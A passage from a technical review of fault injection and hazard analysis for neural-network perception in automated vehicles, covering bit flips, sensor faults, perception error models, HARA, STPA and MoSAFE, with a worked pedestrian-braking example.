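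### From a corrupted output to a car leaving its lane

These results all measure how often or how badly the output is corrupted, whereas a safety goal concerns how the car behaves. In the running example, a fault that hides the pedestrian in one image barely delays the braking, while a flipped weight that hides her in every image leads to a collision. Under IVMOD-SDC, the first fault counts as one corrupted image and the second as a series of images corrupted in the same way. The counts would be the same if the missing object were a parked car on the far side of the road. A tester therefore has to let the car drive to find out whether it brakes in time.

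In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues injected faults into two driving systems running in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The systems were OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system for more than 250 car models, and Learning by Cheating, a research agent that drives without a human. Using definitions based on STPA, they counted a hazard when the car followed another too closely or left its lane by more than a set distance at speed.

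Learning by Cheating has about 680 million weight bits, so random flips will seldom hit the most harmful bits. Schmedding and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by estimated importance, (g·w)², where w is the weight and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's error on real driving footage. They flipped two bits at a time, because error-correcting memory repairs single flips but can only detect double ones.

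In OpenPilot, 2.6% of 1,000 random faults led to a hazard, compared with 22.7% of faults in the 50 most important weights. In Learning by Cheating, the corresponding rates were 5.9% and 14%, and every hazard ended in a crash. OpenPilot crashed in only 0.1% of runs with random faults and 0.5% of runs with faults in the top 50 weights, largely because it often handed control back to the driver. It did so in 21.4% of runs with random faults but 18.3% of those with faults in the top 50 weights, even though faults in those weights caused far more hazards. Its safety checks apparently miss some of the faults that matter most. The results for important weights help locate vulnerabilities but should not be read as failure rates, since stray particles strike weights regardless of their importance.

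The team also tested a protection called Ranger, which clips intermediate values to the range seen in fault-free runs, removing numbers like 10³⁸. In case studies of Learning by Cheating, it cut crashes from 100% to zero for faults in layers 10 and 30. For a fault in layer 37, near the output, every run still crashed, because a clipped value is still wrong and few layers remain to reduce its effect.

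Hegde and colleagues, also in Turin, go further in connecting individual faults to vehicle behaviour. Their method, TIARA, first tests every weight on still images, then runs only the worst faults in a full vehicle simulation. They applied it to two functions that use YOLOP's lane-line output. Lane centring, tested at 12 km/h, keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Emergency lane keeping, tested at 60 km/h, steers the car back when it drifts towards the edge. The nine scenarios combined a straight road, a bend and another vehicle cutting in with daylight, night and rain.

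In the static step, they flipped the most significant bit of each of the 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and ran the network on three images per scenario. They recorded how far each flip shifted the estimated lane centre. The largest shift was 4 centimetres on the straight road, 50 centimetres in the bend and 1.3 metres in the scenario with the other vehicle. Faults in layers 15 to 33 had no effect. Some of those layers serve object detection and drivable-area estimation rather than lane detection, so a pedestrian-detection function could well depend on layers that this analysis would mark as harmless.

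The dynamic step simulated the 1,000 worst faults from each scenario in SCANeR, a commercial vehicle simulator. Each fault was present from the start of a 23-second drive in which the camera, network, steering controller and vehicle affected one another. The table gives the results for lane centring. The middle columns give the share of faults that raised peak lateral acceleration above 1.5 times its fault-free value.

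| Conditions | Straight road | Bend | Other vehicle cuts in | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1.2% | 6.5% | 44.4% | 2 |
| Night | 2.0% | 3.1% | 66% | 3 |
| Rain | 7.6% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 9 |

Most of the faults that disturbed the steering did not make the car leave its lane, because the controller corrected the error in time. Hegde and colleagues report that 0.2% to 0.9% of the worst 1,000 faults caused critical failures, though at one point they describe this as a share of all possible faults. If the static step missed nothing, nine lane departures among 7.94 million weights would be a rate closer to one in 900,000.

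To check the static ranking, they ran 200 high-ranked, 200 low-ranked and 200 apparently harmless faults in the simulator in daylight. On the straight road, the high-ranked faults produced lateral accelerations of up to 5.7 m/s², while the other two groups stayed at or below about 0.14 m/s². They also tested five high-ranked and five low-ranked faults with the network running on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles. The high-ranked faults caused two lane departures and the low-ranked faults caused none, the same as without the embedded computer. This agreement is encouraging, though ten faults is a small sample.

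TIARA took about 6,650 hours of computing, nearly all of it in the static step. Hegde and colleagues did not simulate a drive for every fault, but they estimate that doing so would have taken 264,000 to 288,000 hours (at least 30 years), roughly 40 to 43 times as long. TIARA's advantage over random sampling is less clear. In a comparison with 1,692 faults per method, TIARA needed 33 hours of simulation and random sampling needed 56, but the 33 hours evidently leave out the static step. On the straight road, 0.24% of TIARA's faults had a large effect on steering, against 0.21% for random sampling, a difference of less than one fault.

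An analyst could check the lane departures in TIARA's output against a safety goal such as "The car shall not leave its lane unintentionally." The acceleration figures are less useful for this. When the other vehicle cut in during daylight, the fault-free car's acceleration peaked at 0.06 m/s², so a fault counted as critical from 0.09 m/s², which most passengers would not notice. The analyst would still have to rate the lane departures, because drifting into an empty lane at 12 km/h may harm nobody, while the same drift at 100 km/h beside a lorry could kill. Hegde and colleagues expect failures to become more frequent at higher speeds, but they didn't test lane centring above 12 km/h.

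## Injecting faults into sensor data and perception outputs

Bit flips cover only one of the five classes of cause. Other causes, such as mud on a lens, a tilted sensor or low sun, leave the chip and the network's weights intact. Testers study these causes by altering either the camera images or lidar point clouds (sets of 3D points that lidar measures) before the network processes them, or the object list that perception sends to the planner.

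In the running example, a tester could add glare to the images and check whether the detector misses the pedestrian, or delete her from the list of detected objects for two seconds. Deleting her is much less work, but the tester then assumes the miss instead of testing whether glare causes one.

| | Altered sensor data | Altered object list |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester must model | The sensor, the physical effect of the fault, and a scene realistic enough for the network | The type, size and timing of the errors |
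| What the test leaves out | Faults in the chip and the weights | The cause, its frequency, and any correction that perception would have made |
| What another vehicle can reuse | Fault models for the same kind of sensor, but not the results | The whole test, if the vehicle has an object list |

### From failure modes to altered images

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues presented *AVFI*, an early tool for this work, in 2018. It ran in the CARLA simulator with a driving agent whose network turned images from one front camera directly into driving commands. Such an agent has no object list, so a tester can only alter its inputs, internals or commands, and AVFI could alter all three. Its camera faults included noise, water drops, and solid or transparent obstructions, and it counted traffic violations per kilometre. The published results, which are preliminary, show more variable driving under camera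 faults and many more violations when the tool delayed the agent's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds.

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) started from a systematic analysis of how cameras fail, which AVFI's short list of camera faults lacked. As in an FMEA, they defined the failure modes of a vehicle camera and analysed their effects and known mitigations. They then wrote a software library that generates the corresponding failed images, and fed these to six object detectors and to a simulator's driving agent. They compared the results with those for clean images to identify which misbehaviour each failure mode could cause.

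An FMEA entry such as "raindrops on the lens" is only a line of text, so someone has to turn it into arithmetic on pixels. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a formula for this case. Their software draws streaks at random positions, lengths and angles. Pixels outside the streaks keep their value. Inside a streak, the new value is

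t × (old value) + (1 − t) × (random noise),

where t is the transparency of the water at that pixel. With t = 0.7 and a noise value of 10, a pixel of brightness 200 drops to 143. The number of streaks, their lengths and angles, and the range of t are all adjustable, so one failure mode becomes a large family of possible faults. Most members of that family may be harmless, and the tester has to find the ones that aren't.

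### FADE and the search for harmful faults

Tian and colleagues built FADE, a fault injection tool for cars that combine camera and lidar. They used FMEA to define 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, sorted by the part of the sensor affected. "Active" faults come from damage or malfunction, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position by a bumpy road. "Passive" faults come from the surroundings, such as snow on the lens or signals from another car's lidar. FADE injects both kinds in the same way, though they don't all seem to fall under one ISO standard. A cracked lens clearly belongs under ISO 26262, while a camera overexposed by low sun looks more like a functional insufficiency with its triggering condition.

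For each fault, FADE generates 100 driving scenarios on motorways, city streets and intersections, and searches each one for harmful settings:

1. It drives the scenario without a fault. If the car breaks a safety rule anyway, FADE skips the scenario.
2. It creates four versions of the fault with random settings, and drives the scenario with each.
3. It scores each version on two measures. One is how much closer the car came to a collision, calculated as the shortest estimated time to collision without the fault minus the shortest with it. The other is how far the car strayed from its fault-free path, added up over all time steps.
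4. It keeps the best-scoring versions, mixes their settings, changes some at random, and drives again.
5. It stops when the top four stay the same for three rounds.

Under the oracle's four rules, the car must avoid collisions, avoid blocking other road users, obey speed limits and red lights, and reach its destination. A fault counts as harmful in a scenario if more than five versions of it cause the car to break a rule.

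The fault-free drive in the first step provides a comparison that Tian and colleagues find missing from the work of Ceccarelli and Secci. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether the injected fault caused a crash or the car would have crashed anyway. Tian and colleagues also object that the earlier study tested only camera-based driving, in which no lidar can make up for a bad image.

The system under test was Baidu Apollo, an open driving system that fuses camera and lidar data. The table lists the eight most harmful camera faults and all eight lidar faults, with the average number of safety violations over ten repetitions. This number is evidently a count of scenarios out of 100.

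| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Changed orientation | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Changed position | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Signals from other lidars | 78.6 |
| Mud spots | 24.9 | Strong light | 65.7 |
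| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Noise from internal circuits | 51.0 |

White balance shifts caused 9.4 violations, ice 2.7 and dust 1.8. The other five camera faults, including a tilted or displaced camera, averaged less than one. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sensors to how Apollo uses them. Lidar provides the distances Apollo needs to avoid obstacles, while the camera mainly helps classify them, so lidar can correct errors from a tilted camera but not vice versa.

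Some of the FADE paper's other explanations are less convincing. It groups ice with heavy snow as a severe obstruction, although ice caused barely a tenth as many violations. It also suggests that Apollo copes better with lost laser beams because it can adapt as a lidar ages. But FADE injects the damage into individual drives, so the experiment can't show adaptation over years. Lost beams also still caused violations in most scenarios.

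FADE also injects pairs of faults that share a cause, such as strong light that overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar. Tian and colleagues found that this combination significantly increased the number of violations. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of a camera miss and a lidar miss in a fault tree would badly underestimate the chance of both in low sun.

These counts are the number of scenarios in which a search designed to find trouble found it, not failure rates. The 95 for a tilted lidar means the search succeeded in nearly every scenario, but it doesn't measure how often a lidar tilts that far. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the allowed range of settings could affect the results, and respond that the search explores whatever range it is given. That doesn't address whether the range is realistic, since a wide enough range would let the search tilt the lidar further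 than any pothole would.

The counts also don't distinguish between hazards. A reddish white balance shift made Apollo mistake green lights for red and stop at the intersection, while a yellowish one made it mistake yellow for green and drive through. Both count as violations, though a hazard analyst would rate them quite differently. Tian and colleagues leave assessing severity to future work.

FADE was compared with two alternatives. One used random settings in place of the guided search and found considerably fewer violations for each lidar fault. The other used an existing set of image and point-cloud corruptions. Its "brightness increasing" corruption caused 9.6 violations, against 28.1 for FADE's overexposure, while fog and mist caused almost none in either FADE or the existing set. The higher counts show that FADE's faults do more harm, which is useful for finding weak spots, but they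 don't show that the faults are more realistic.

The better evidence on realism comes from a physical vehicle running an educational version of Apollo. The team covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it to imitate mud, turned the lidar, moved its mounting, and shone a powerful flashlight at both sensors. Cardboard boxes represented other road users. For each fault, the team made five selections of ten violations from the simulations and tried to reproduce them. On average, they reproduced 60% of the violations for the covered lens, 62% for the confetti, 82% for the turned lidar, 80% for the moved lidar, and 92% for the light.

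These rates suggest that the simulator is a fair guide to Apollo's weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about the faults themselves, because the team set up the physical faults to match the simulated ones rather than damage found on cars in use. The team also describes no fault-free drives of the physical car, so some violations could have had other causes.

*Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) supports the finding about lidar. It connected CARLA to Autoware and changed the sensor data passing between them, either cutting off a sensor or adding severe noise. Lidar and gyroscope faults often led to erratic motion and collisions, while Autoware tolerated faults in satellite positioning and the accelerometer. Detector tests would miss the gyroscope problem, because a gyroscope helps the car work out its position and heading, and a fault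 there can cause a crash even if the detector finds every pedestrian.

### Perception error models

A tester who bypasses the sensors has to supply perception errors directly. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and Cherian (2020) proposed doing this in simulation. They argued that developers can't tell from the usual accuracy scores whether perception is good enough for the decisions that depend on it.

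*PEM* (2023) gives the idea a formal definition. Let W = {o₁, …, oₙ} be the set of real objects around the car, each described by parameters such as position and size. The sensors S and the perception software P turn this into a set of reported objects, W̃ = {õ₁, …, õₘ}, and the planner works from W̃. A perception error model (PEM) is a function that approximates S and P together:

PEM(W) ≈ P(S(W)) = W̃ = W + E,

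where E is the perception error. The plus sign is shorthand, because E can remove an object as well as change its parameters. In the running example, W contains the pedestrian and W̃ doesn't.

*CoPEM* (2022) extends perception error models to cooperative perception and builds each one from pairs of simpler models. Each pair applies under one condition, such as the object being in a particular region around the car. The first model in the pair determines whether perception detects the object, and the second draws the errors in the object's parameters from a probability distribution. For example, objects directly ahead might have a high detection rate and small position errors, while distant objects might have a lower detection rate and larger errors.

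Because misses in consecutive frames can be correlated, the reported scene in such a model also has to depend on earlier errors:

W̃ₜ = f(Wₜ, Eₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₂, …),

with some randomness in f. The simplest version remembers only whether perception missed the object in the previous frame. Suppose that a detected pedestrian has a 0.26% chance of being missed in the next frame, and a missed one has a 95% chance of being missed again. Over a long drive, this model misses her in 5% of frames, just like a model that decides afresh each time with a 5% chance. At 20 frames a second, though, 18% of its gaps last at least 1.7 seconds (0.95³³ ≈ 0.18), while the model without memory practically never produces one. A tester who matched only the miss rate could choose either model and reach opposite conclusions about whether the car brakes in time.

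More elaborate models learn these patterns from data. Nascimento and colleagues cite examples that use hidden Markov models and recurrent neural networks to learn how errors persist. They also criticise some perception error models for starting only from real objects, which makes phantom objects hard to produce. The criticism fits the pairs in *CoPEM*, which can drop or shift an object but cannot add one that isn't there. It doesn't apply to the general definition of a perception error model, which doesn't require every reported object to match a real one.

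Simple error models also let engineers analyse a controller mathematically, which is very difficult with a neural network in the loop. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reduces perception errors to missed detections and measurement noise. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers random jumps, noise, and bias within known bounds. Any resulting guarantee holds only as far as the real detector's errors fit the model.

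### Six kinds of error at an intersection

Nascimento and colleagues inject errors without fitting them to any detector. They call these errors hallucinations, by which they mean both missed objects and phantoms. In their simulation, an automated car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights and must cross a one-way street. Five other cars with right of way approach along that street at up to 54 km/h. The control software predicts when the intersection will be free and adjusts the car's speed to cross in a gap.

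Perception in this experiment is not a neural network. The simulator supplies the true positions of the other cars, a filter removes those that the automated car could not see, and a sensor model adds some uncertainty. The injector then changes the result in one of six ways:

- Missed detection removes one of the first three crossing cars.
- Phantom perception adds a car that doesn't exist.
- A blind region hides every car within a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide on the left, where the traffic comes from.
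- Angular drift rotates the reported positions by 5 to 25 degrees, as if someone had turned the camera.
- Linear drift multiplies each car's distance to the intersection by the same random factor between 0 and 2.
- Latency delays the information by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.

The team ran 18,356 simulations, 8,695 of them without injected errors. The probability of injection ranged from 1% to 50%. In intermittent mode, the software made a random draw in every cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds to determine whether to inject an error. In permanent mode, it made one draw per run and kept any injected error until the end.

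The table gives the results for each type. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) were twice as high with injection as without it. The last column shows how much closer the car came, on average, to the nearest crossing car.

| Error | Odds ratio for collision | Reduction in minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
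| Blind region | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom perception | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

Without fault injection, roughly one run in a hundred ended in a collision. Across all fault types, injection tripled the odds of a collision and reduced the average minimum distance from 8.62 to 7.02 metres.

Within each type, individual effects differed widely from the average. Drift of 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but drift to the left had no significant effect at any size. Errors that involved the first crossing car, whether a miss or a phantom, raised the odds about sixfold, while errors that involved the third cut them to a quarter. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these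 differences mainly to the layout of the intersection and the timing of the traffic, so the ranking in the table could be quite different at another intersection.

A more serious problem is that the average distance reported for permanent mode, 6.89 metres, is too low to result from the injected errors alone. The five injection probabilities average 18%, so about 82% of the runs in this mode should have contained no error. If those runs had kept the baseline distance of 8.62 metres, the average would have been at least 7.05 metres, even if every run with an error had ended at a distance of zero. Either switching on the injector changed something else about the simulation, or the runs did not follow the published description.

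The collision results look sounder. Injection probabilities of 1% and 5% had no significant effect on the odds of a collision, while 50% multiplied them by 8.5, as one would expect if the errors caused the crashes. The odds ratios average over the many runs without an error, so they probably understate the danger when an error does occur. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors were active.

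### Causes or effects

Nascimento and colleagues argue that injecting the effects of faults makes the test independent of the details of sensors and networks. Mud, a bit flip and poor training can all remove the same car from the object list, so one test covers all three, on any vehicle that has such a list. Testers can also start before anyone understands how a new sensor fails. The method needs little computing power, and the team ran all its simulations on a laptop.

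The objection to injecting errors without modelling their causes is that the experiment can't show how often those errors occur. Missed detection had the highest odds ratio, but to know the risk, a developer also needs to know how often the detector misses a car for that long. The experiment also gives no evidence that the injected errors are realistic. Linear drift can place a car that is 100 metres from the intersection anywhere between 0 and 200 metres away, whereas the half-degree camera tilt in the earlier example moved a pedestrian from 40 metres to 53 at most. A developer who learns that missed cars cause collisions still doesn't know whether to clean the lens, retrain the network or replace the memory.

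Whether a tilted sensor causes drift in the object list depends on how the car combines its sensors. Nascimento and colleagues describe angular drift as a form of miscalibration, and in their simulation a large rotation to the right was the most dangerous setting. In FADE's tests of Apollo, a tilted camera caused violations in fewer than 1% of scenarios because the lidar data corrected the error, while a tilted lidar caused them in 95%. A test that injects drift directly into the object list therefore represents only the case where nothing has corrected the error.

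Nascimento and colleagues answer part of this. They link each type of error to plausible causes, such as an overloaded graphics processor for latency or poor generalisation for missed detections, and they present their method as a complement to sensor-level injection. They accept that their numbers apply only to one intersection, with simplified perception and control, but they expect the list of error types and the injection method to apply elsewhere. Linking errors to causes shows that an error could happen, but not how large or how frequent it would be.

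Developers can also repair the planner, which weakens the objection about repairs. If deleting the pedestrian for half a second made the car accelerate, a developer could change the planner to remember objects that have just disappeared. The same test can also show the longest gap the car can tolerate, which gives the perception team a limit to design for. In the running example, that limit is 1.7 seconds, whatever causes the gap.

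Injecting causes does not show how often faults occur either. FADE does not estimate how often a lidar slips out of position, but a fleet operator could count such cases in service records, whereas nobody could look up the rate of "linear drift". A developer could also combine the two methods by running altered images through the real detector, recording which errors result and how long they last, and fitting a perception error model to the record. That would replace guessed errors with measured ones and still allow thousands of simulations that take little compute. However, the model would describe only that detector, and the developer would have to refit it after every retraining.

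## What hazard analysis says about learned perception

A tester who deletes a pedestrian from the object list has to choose how long the pedestrian stays missing and how far away the car is at the time. The hazard analysis seldom contains those numbers, though it is the obvious place to look for them.

### The running example in a HARA

In a HARA, analysts rate each combination of hazard and driving situation on three scales, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce from ISO 26262. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure is how often the driving situation arises, whether or not anything goes wrong, and runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

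The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with the strictest development requirements at D. Combinations below A get the label QM, for quality management, which means no special safety requirements apply. ISO sets this out as a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

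In the running example, the hazard is that the car holds its speed towards a person in its lane. A collision at 50 km/h can kill the person, so the severity is S3. If nobody in the car is watching the road, controllability is C3. Exposure is harder to rate because it depends on how the analysts describe the situation. The ratings below are plausible illustrations.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
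|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving with pedestrians about, nobody supervising | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Pedestrian steps out at short range, nobody supervising | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| The same, in low sun | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| Pedestrian steps out at short range, driver watching the road | S3 | E3 | C2 | B |

The third row shows a problem for learned components. Mentioning low sun lowers the exposure and the level because low sun is rare, even though this detector is likely to miss her in those conditions. Analysts can therefore lower a level by describing the situation in more detail, without making the car any safer.

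Suppose the analysts settle on level C and write the safety goal "The car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its lane." They list "pedestrian not detected" as a possible cause. A tester can't inject that fault as written, because the car could miss the pedestrian for one frame or three seconds, at 100 metres or at 10, because of a flipped bit or glare from the sun.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) does not cover the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems. Level C therefore determines how carefully the developer must guard against faults, such as corrupted weights, but does not limit how often an intact detector may miss people in glare.

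### The running example in STPA

For STPA, the analysts draw the control loop. The planner commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the camera and detector report the road back to the planner. The analysts then take each command and ask in which contexts it would be unsafe, using four standard prompts. For the command "brake", the answers might be these:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
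|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Given when it should not be | The planner brakes hard for a phantom with a lorry close behind |
| Given too early or too late | The planner brakes only when the car is too close to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes before the car has stopped |

This list is more useful than the HARA entry because it separates cases by timing. A missed pedestrian can lead to the first, third or fourth action. If the detector never reports her, the car doesn't brake. If it detects her late, the car brakes late. If it loses her during braking, a planner with no memory may release the brakes.

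The last step in STPA is to explain how each unsafe action could occur. For the first action, the causal scenario is again that perception missed the pedestrian. Careful analysts would add a reason, such as low sun, so an STPA can include a cause that the HARA often omits. But "too late" is still not quantified, and STPA doesn't require analysts to quantify it.

### From "not detected" to nine frames

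We can calculate the number with simple mechanics. In a harder version of the example, the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, so she first becomes visible to the camera at 30 metres instead of 40. The car also brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 8. Its speed is still 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the brakes still respond 0.3 seconds after the first detection.

Braking from that speed takes v²/(2a) = 13.9²/14 = 13.8 metres. The car covers another 4.2 metres before the brakes respond. That leaves 30 − 13.8 − 4.2 = 12.0 metres, which the car covers in about 0.87 seconds. In general, the time available for detection is

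T = (d − v·t − v²/(2a)) / v,

where d is the distance at which the pedestrian first becomes visible and t is the brakes' response time.

At 10 frames a second, with the first frame taken when she appears, eight consecutive misses delay the first detection to 0.8 seconds, and the car still stops in time. A ninth miss delays it to 0.9 seconds, and the car hits her. The formula also gives the impact speed.

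| Consecutive misses | First detection | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 s | No impact |
| 9 | 0.9 s | 9 km/h |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 18 km/h |
| 12 | 1.2 s | 29 km/h |
| 15 | 1.5 s | 40 km/h |

"Pedestrian not detected" has now become "pedestrian in the lane at 30 metres, absent from the object list for nine or more frames in a row". A test tool could inject this failure, and a developer could look for it in recordings of the real detector. The description still doesn't specify a cause, so it applies whatever the cause is.

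This limit depends heavily on the assumptions, though. The number of tolerable misses falls from eight to three at 60 km/h, and from eight to four on a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s². Requiring the car to stop one metre short of the pedestrian lowers the limit by one frame, as does a planner that waits for a second detection before it acts. If the pedestrian appears just after the camera has taken a frame, the car loses nearly another 0.1 seconds. The limit is better stated in seconds, because a camera running at 20 frames a second could miss 17 frames.

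The model also assumes that the braking force is constant from the moment the brakes respond, and that the detector reports the right distance once it finds the pedestrian. It assumes that she stands still, that the car cannot steer around her, and that no other sensor helps. The calculation includes only a single gap in detection at the start, so it does not cover a detector that finds her and then loses her.

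*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) links a HARA and STPA to a state machine that describes how a hazardous situation turns into a loss or returns to normal, and generates test scenarios from all three. For a T-junction, this produced 1,880 simulations with different speeds, road friction and times to collision. Evasive steering avoided a collision in 81% of cases and cut the average remaining impact speed from 18.9 km/h with braking alone to 9.0 km/h.

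But they assume that the perception system can recognise a hazard whenever one is present, so the results describe what happens after a successful detection. A tester might still use the results for late detections. In the example above, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds when the pedestrian appears, and each missed frame reduces it by 0.1 seconds, so nine missed frames would correspond to a scenario that starts with about 1.3 seconds to collision.

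### Working backwards with MoSAFE

MoSAFE, the 2024 method that accompanies STEAM, turns this kind of calculation into a procedure. An engineer first models the vehicle's behaviour without perception software, then adds the software and works backwards to the detector.

The worked example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and should brake gently, at 1 m/s², to stop five metres behind it. The engineer injects interruptions in the braking, during which the car holds its speed or accelerates. If the remaining distance becomes too short for gentle braking, the car brakes harder, up to 8 m/s². Interruptions can come at any time and in any number, so there are too many cases to simulate. MoSAFE avoids this with a theorem that, for any set of interruptions, one continuous interruption of the same total length at the worst moment leads to a higher impact speed. The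 engineer therefore only needs to find the worst single interruption of each length.

| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No impact | None |
| 1.97–2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0 |
| 2.29–2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76–3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3 |

The severity classes apply to belted people in the front seats of the striking car. Pedestrians would need a much stricter scale, because being hit at 19 km/h can injure them badly.

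The next step is to find which inputs to each software component would cause such an interruption. MoSAFE uses the weakest precondition, a concept from program verification that here means the largest set of inputs that would produce the given behaviour. This is easy to find for the planner, which stops braking whenever the other vehicle is missing from its input. The planner is preceded by a tracker, which retains a vehicle for a fixed number of frames after the detector loses it. An exact precondition for the tracker is difficult to write down, so the method uses the cautious approximation that a collision requires at least 19 missed detections among the 150 frames of the approach.

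The procedure stops at the neural network, because nobody can write down which images would make it miss a vehicle 19 times. The developer then measures how often the detector produces the hazardous pattern, using recordings sorted by conditions such as weather and road type. The analysis produces an upper limit on that frequency and a fault tree whose entries are patterns over time instead of single events.

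ISO 21448 requires developers to identify triggering conditions, but the MoSAFE paper argues that this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A miss can depend on image noise or the look of a whole scene, in ways nobody can put into words. By this argument, if the hazardous pattern is rare enough in every class of conditions, the developer has a statistical case for safety without knowing the cause of any individual miss. This is sound for deciding whether to release a car but less useful for repairing one, and the paper accepts that knowing the cause would make an insufficiency easier to fix.

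The developers also checked the method on a real driving system in a detailed simulator. Their calibrated model predicted that 16 or fewer consecutive missed frames would be safe. In 100 runs at each number of missed frames, 23 caused no collisions, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused collisions in every run. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the model assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can while braking is interrupted. All 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. The developers conclude that bounding the chance of 24 or more misses in any 56 consecutive frames would bound the risk of a collision in this scenario.

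That conclusion uses the simulated limit of 24 instead of the cautious 16, and a hundred runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%. More seriously, the experiment tested only consecutive misses and relied on the model for the claim that scattered misses are no worse. That claim depends on a tracker that can hide missed detections but never add any. A tracker that waits for several detections in a row does add some, and such a rule kept the car from ever braking in the earlier flickering example.

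Of the methods in this section, MoSAFE produces the output that a test tool could most easily read. "At least 24 misses in 56 frames, while approaching a stationary vehicle" specifies the place, form and duration of an error and the situation in which it matters, and the validation runs injected errors of this kind. The analysis also shows which errors matter less. If the car braked at only half the required strength throughout the approach, it would overshoot by less than two metres and still not touch the vehicle ahead. The six scenarios analysed so far involve only braking, accelerating or giving way, with steering left to future work. The method doesn't suit end-to-end networks, which have no readable object list to attach a pattern to.

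### A stop sign requirement on its way down

The use case that Hawkins wrote for BSI, the British standards body, works in the more usual direction, deriving a requirement on the network from one on the vehicle. It calculates the acceptable probability of missing any one stop sign from the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and the number it will meet in that distance. The architect then considers the frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs, and the distance required for a comfortable stop.

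Three requirements result. The first is the 95% figure for frames within 80 metres. The second is ambiguously worded but apparently requires the detector to report no sign in at least 99% of frames that contain none. The third requires detected signs to be within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins gives no figure for the acceptable misses per 1,000 miles and no calculation that leads to the 95%, so a reader cannot check whether the 95% follows from the acceptable miss rate.

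The 95% requirement is lax if it is an average over all signs, but strict if it applies to each sign separately. At 50 km/h and 10 frames a second, the camera captures 57 frames while the car covers the last 80 metres. Under the stricter reading, the detector could miss a sign in at most two of those frames, which rules out long gaps in detection.

In the next step, Hawkins replaces all three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Qutub and colleagues found this metric misleading for hardware faults. It measures position by how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, not in metres. Hawkins says that developers have to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the three original requirements, but doesn't provide that justification. The requirement given to the test team therefore includes no distance, duration or count of missed signs.

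The most useful part for a test tool is a table of conditions under which the detector must maintain its score. It lists four levels each of rain and fog, glare from three angles or none, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. A program could read this table and generate the images. The table gives 1,728 combinations, though not all can occur together, and Hawkins requires training data for every viable one. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If these were spread evenly over all the combinations, each would have about 30 images, fewer than one per class of sign. Hawkins reports a shortage of images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones to make up for it.

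Unlike the HARA entry, this table would lead a tester in the running example to try low sun from several angles. The tester would then score each test by average precision, which can't show whether the detector lost the pedestrian for nine frames in a row.

### Starting from the network's weaknesses

Another approach starts from the general limitations of neural networks. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) take five known limitations: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They assess each one with a HARA and with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), its counterpart in the automotive cybersecurity standard. They study camera perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time.

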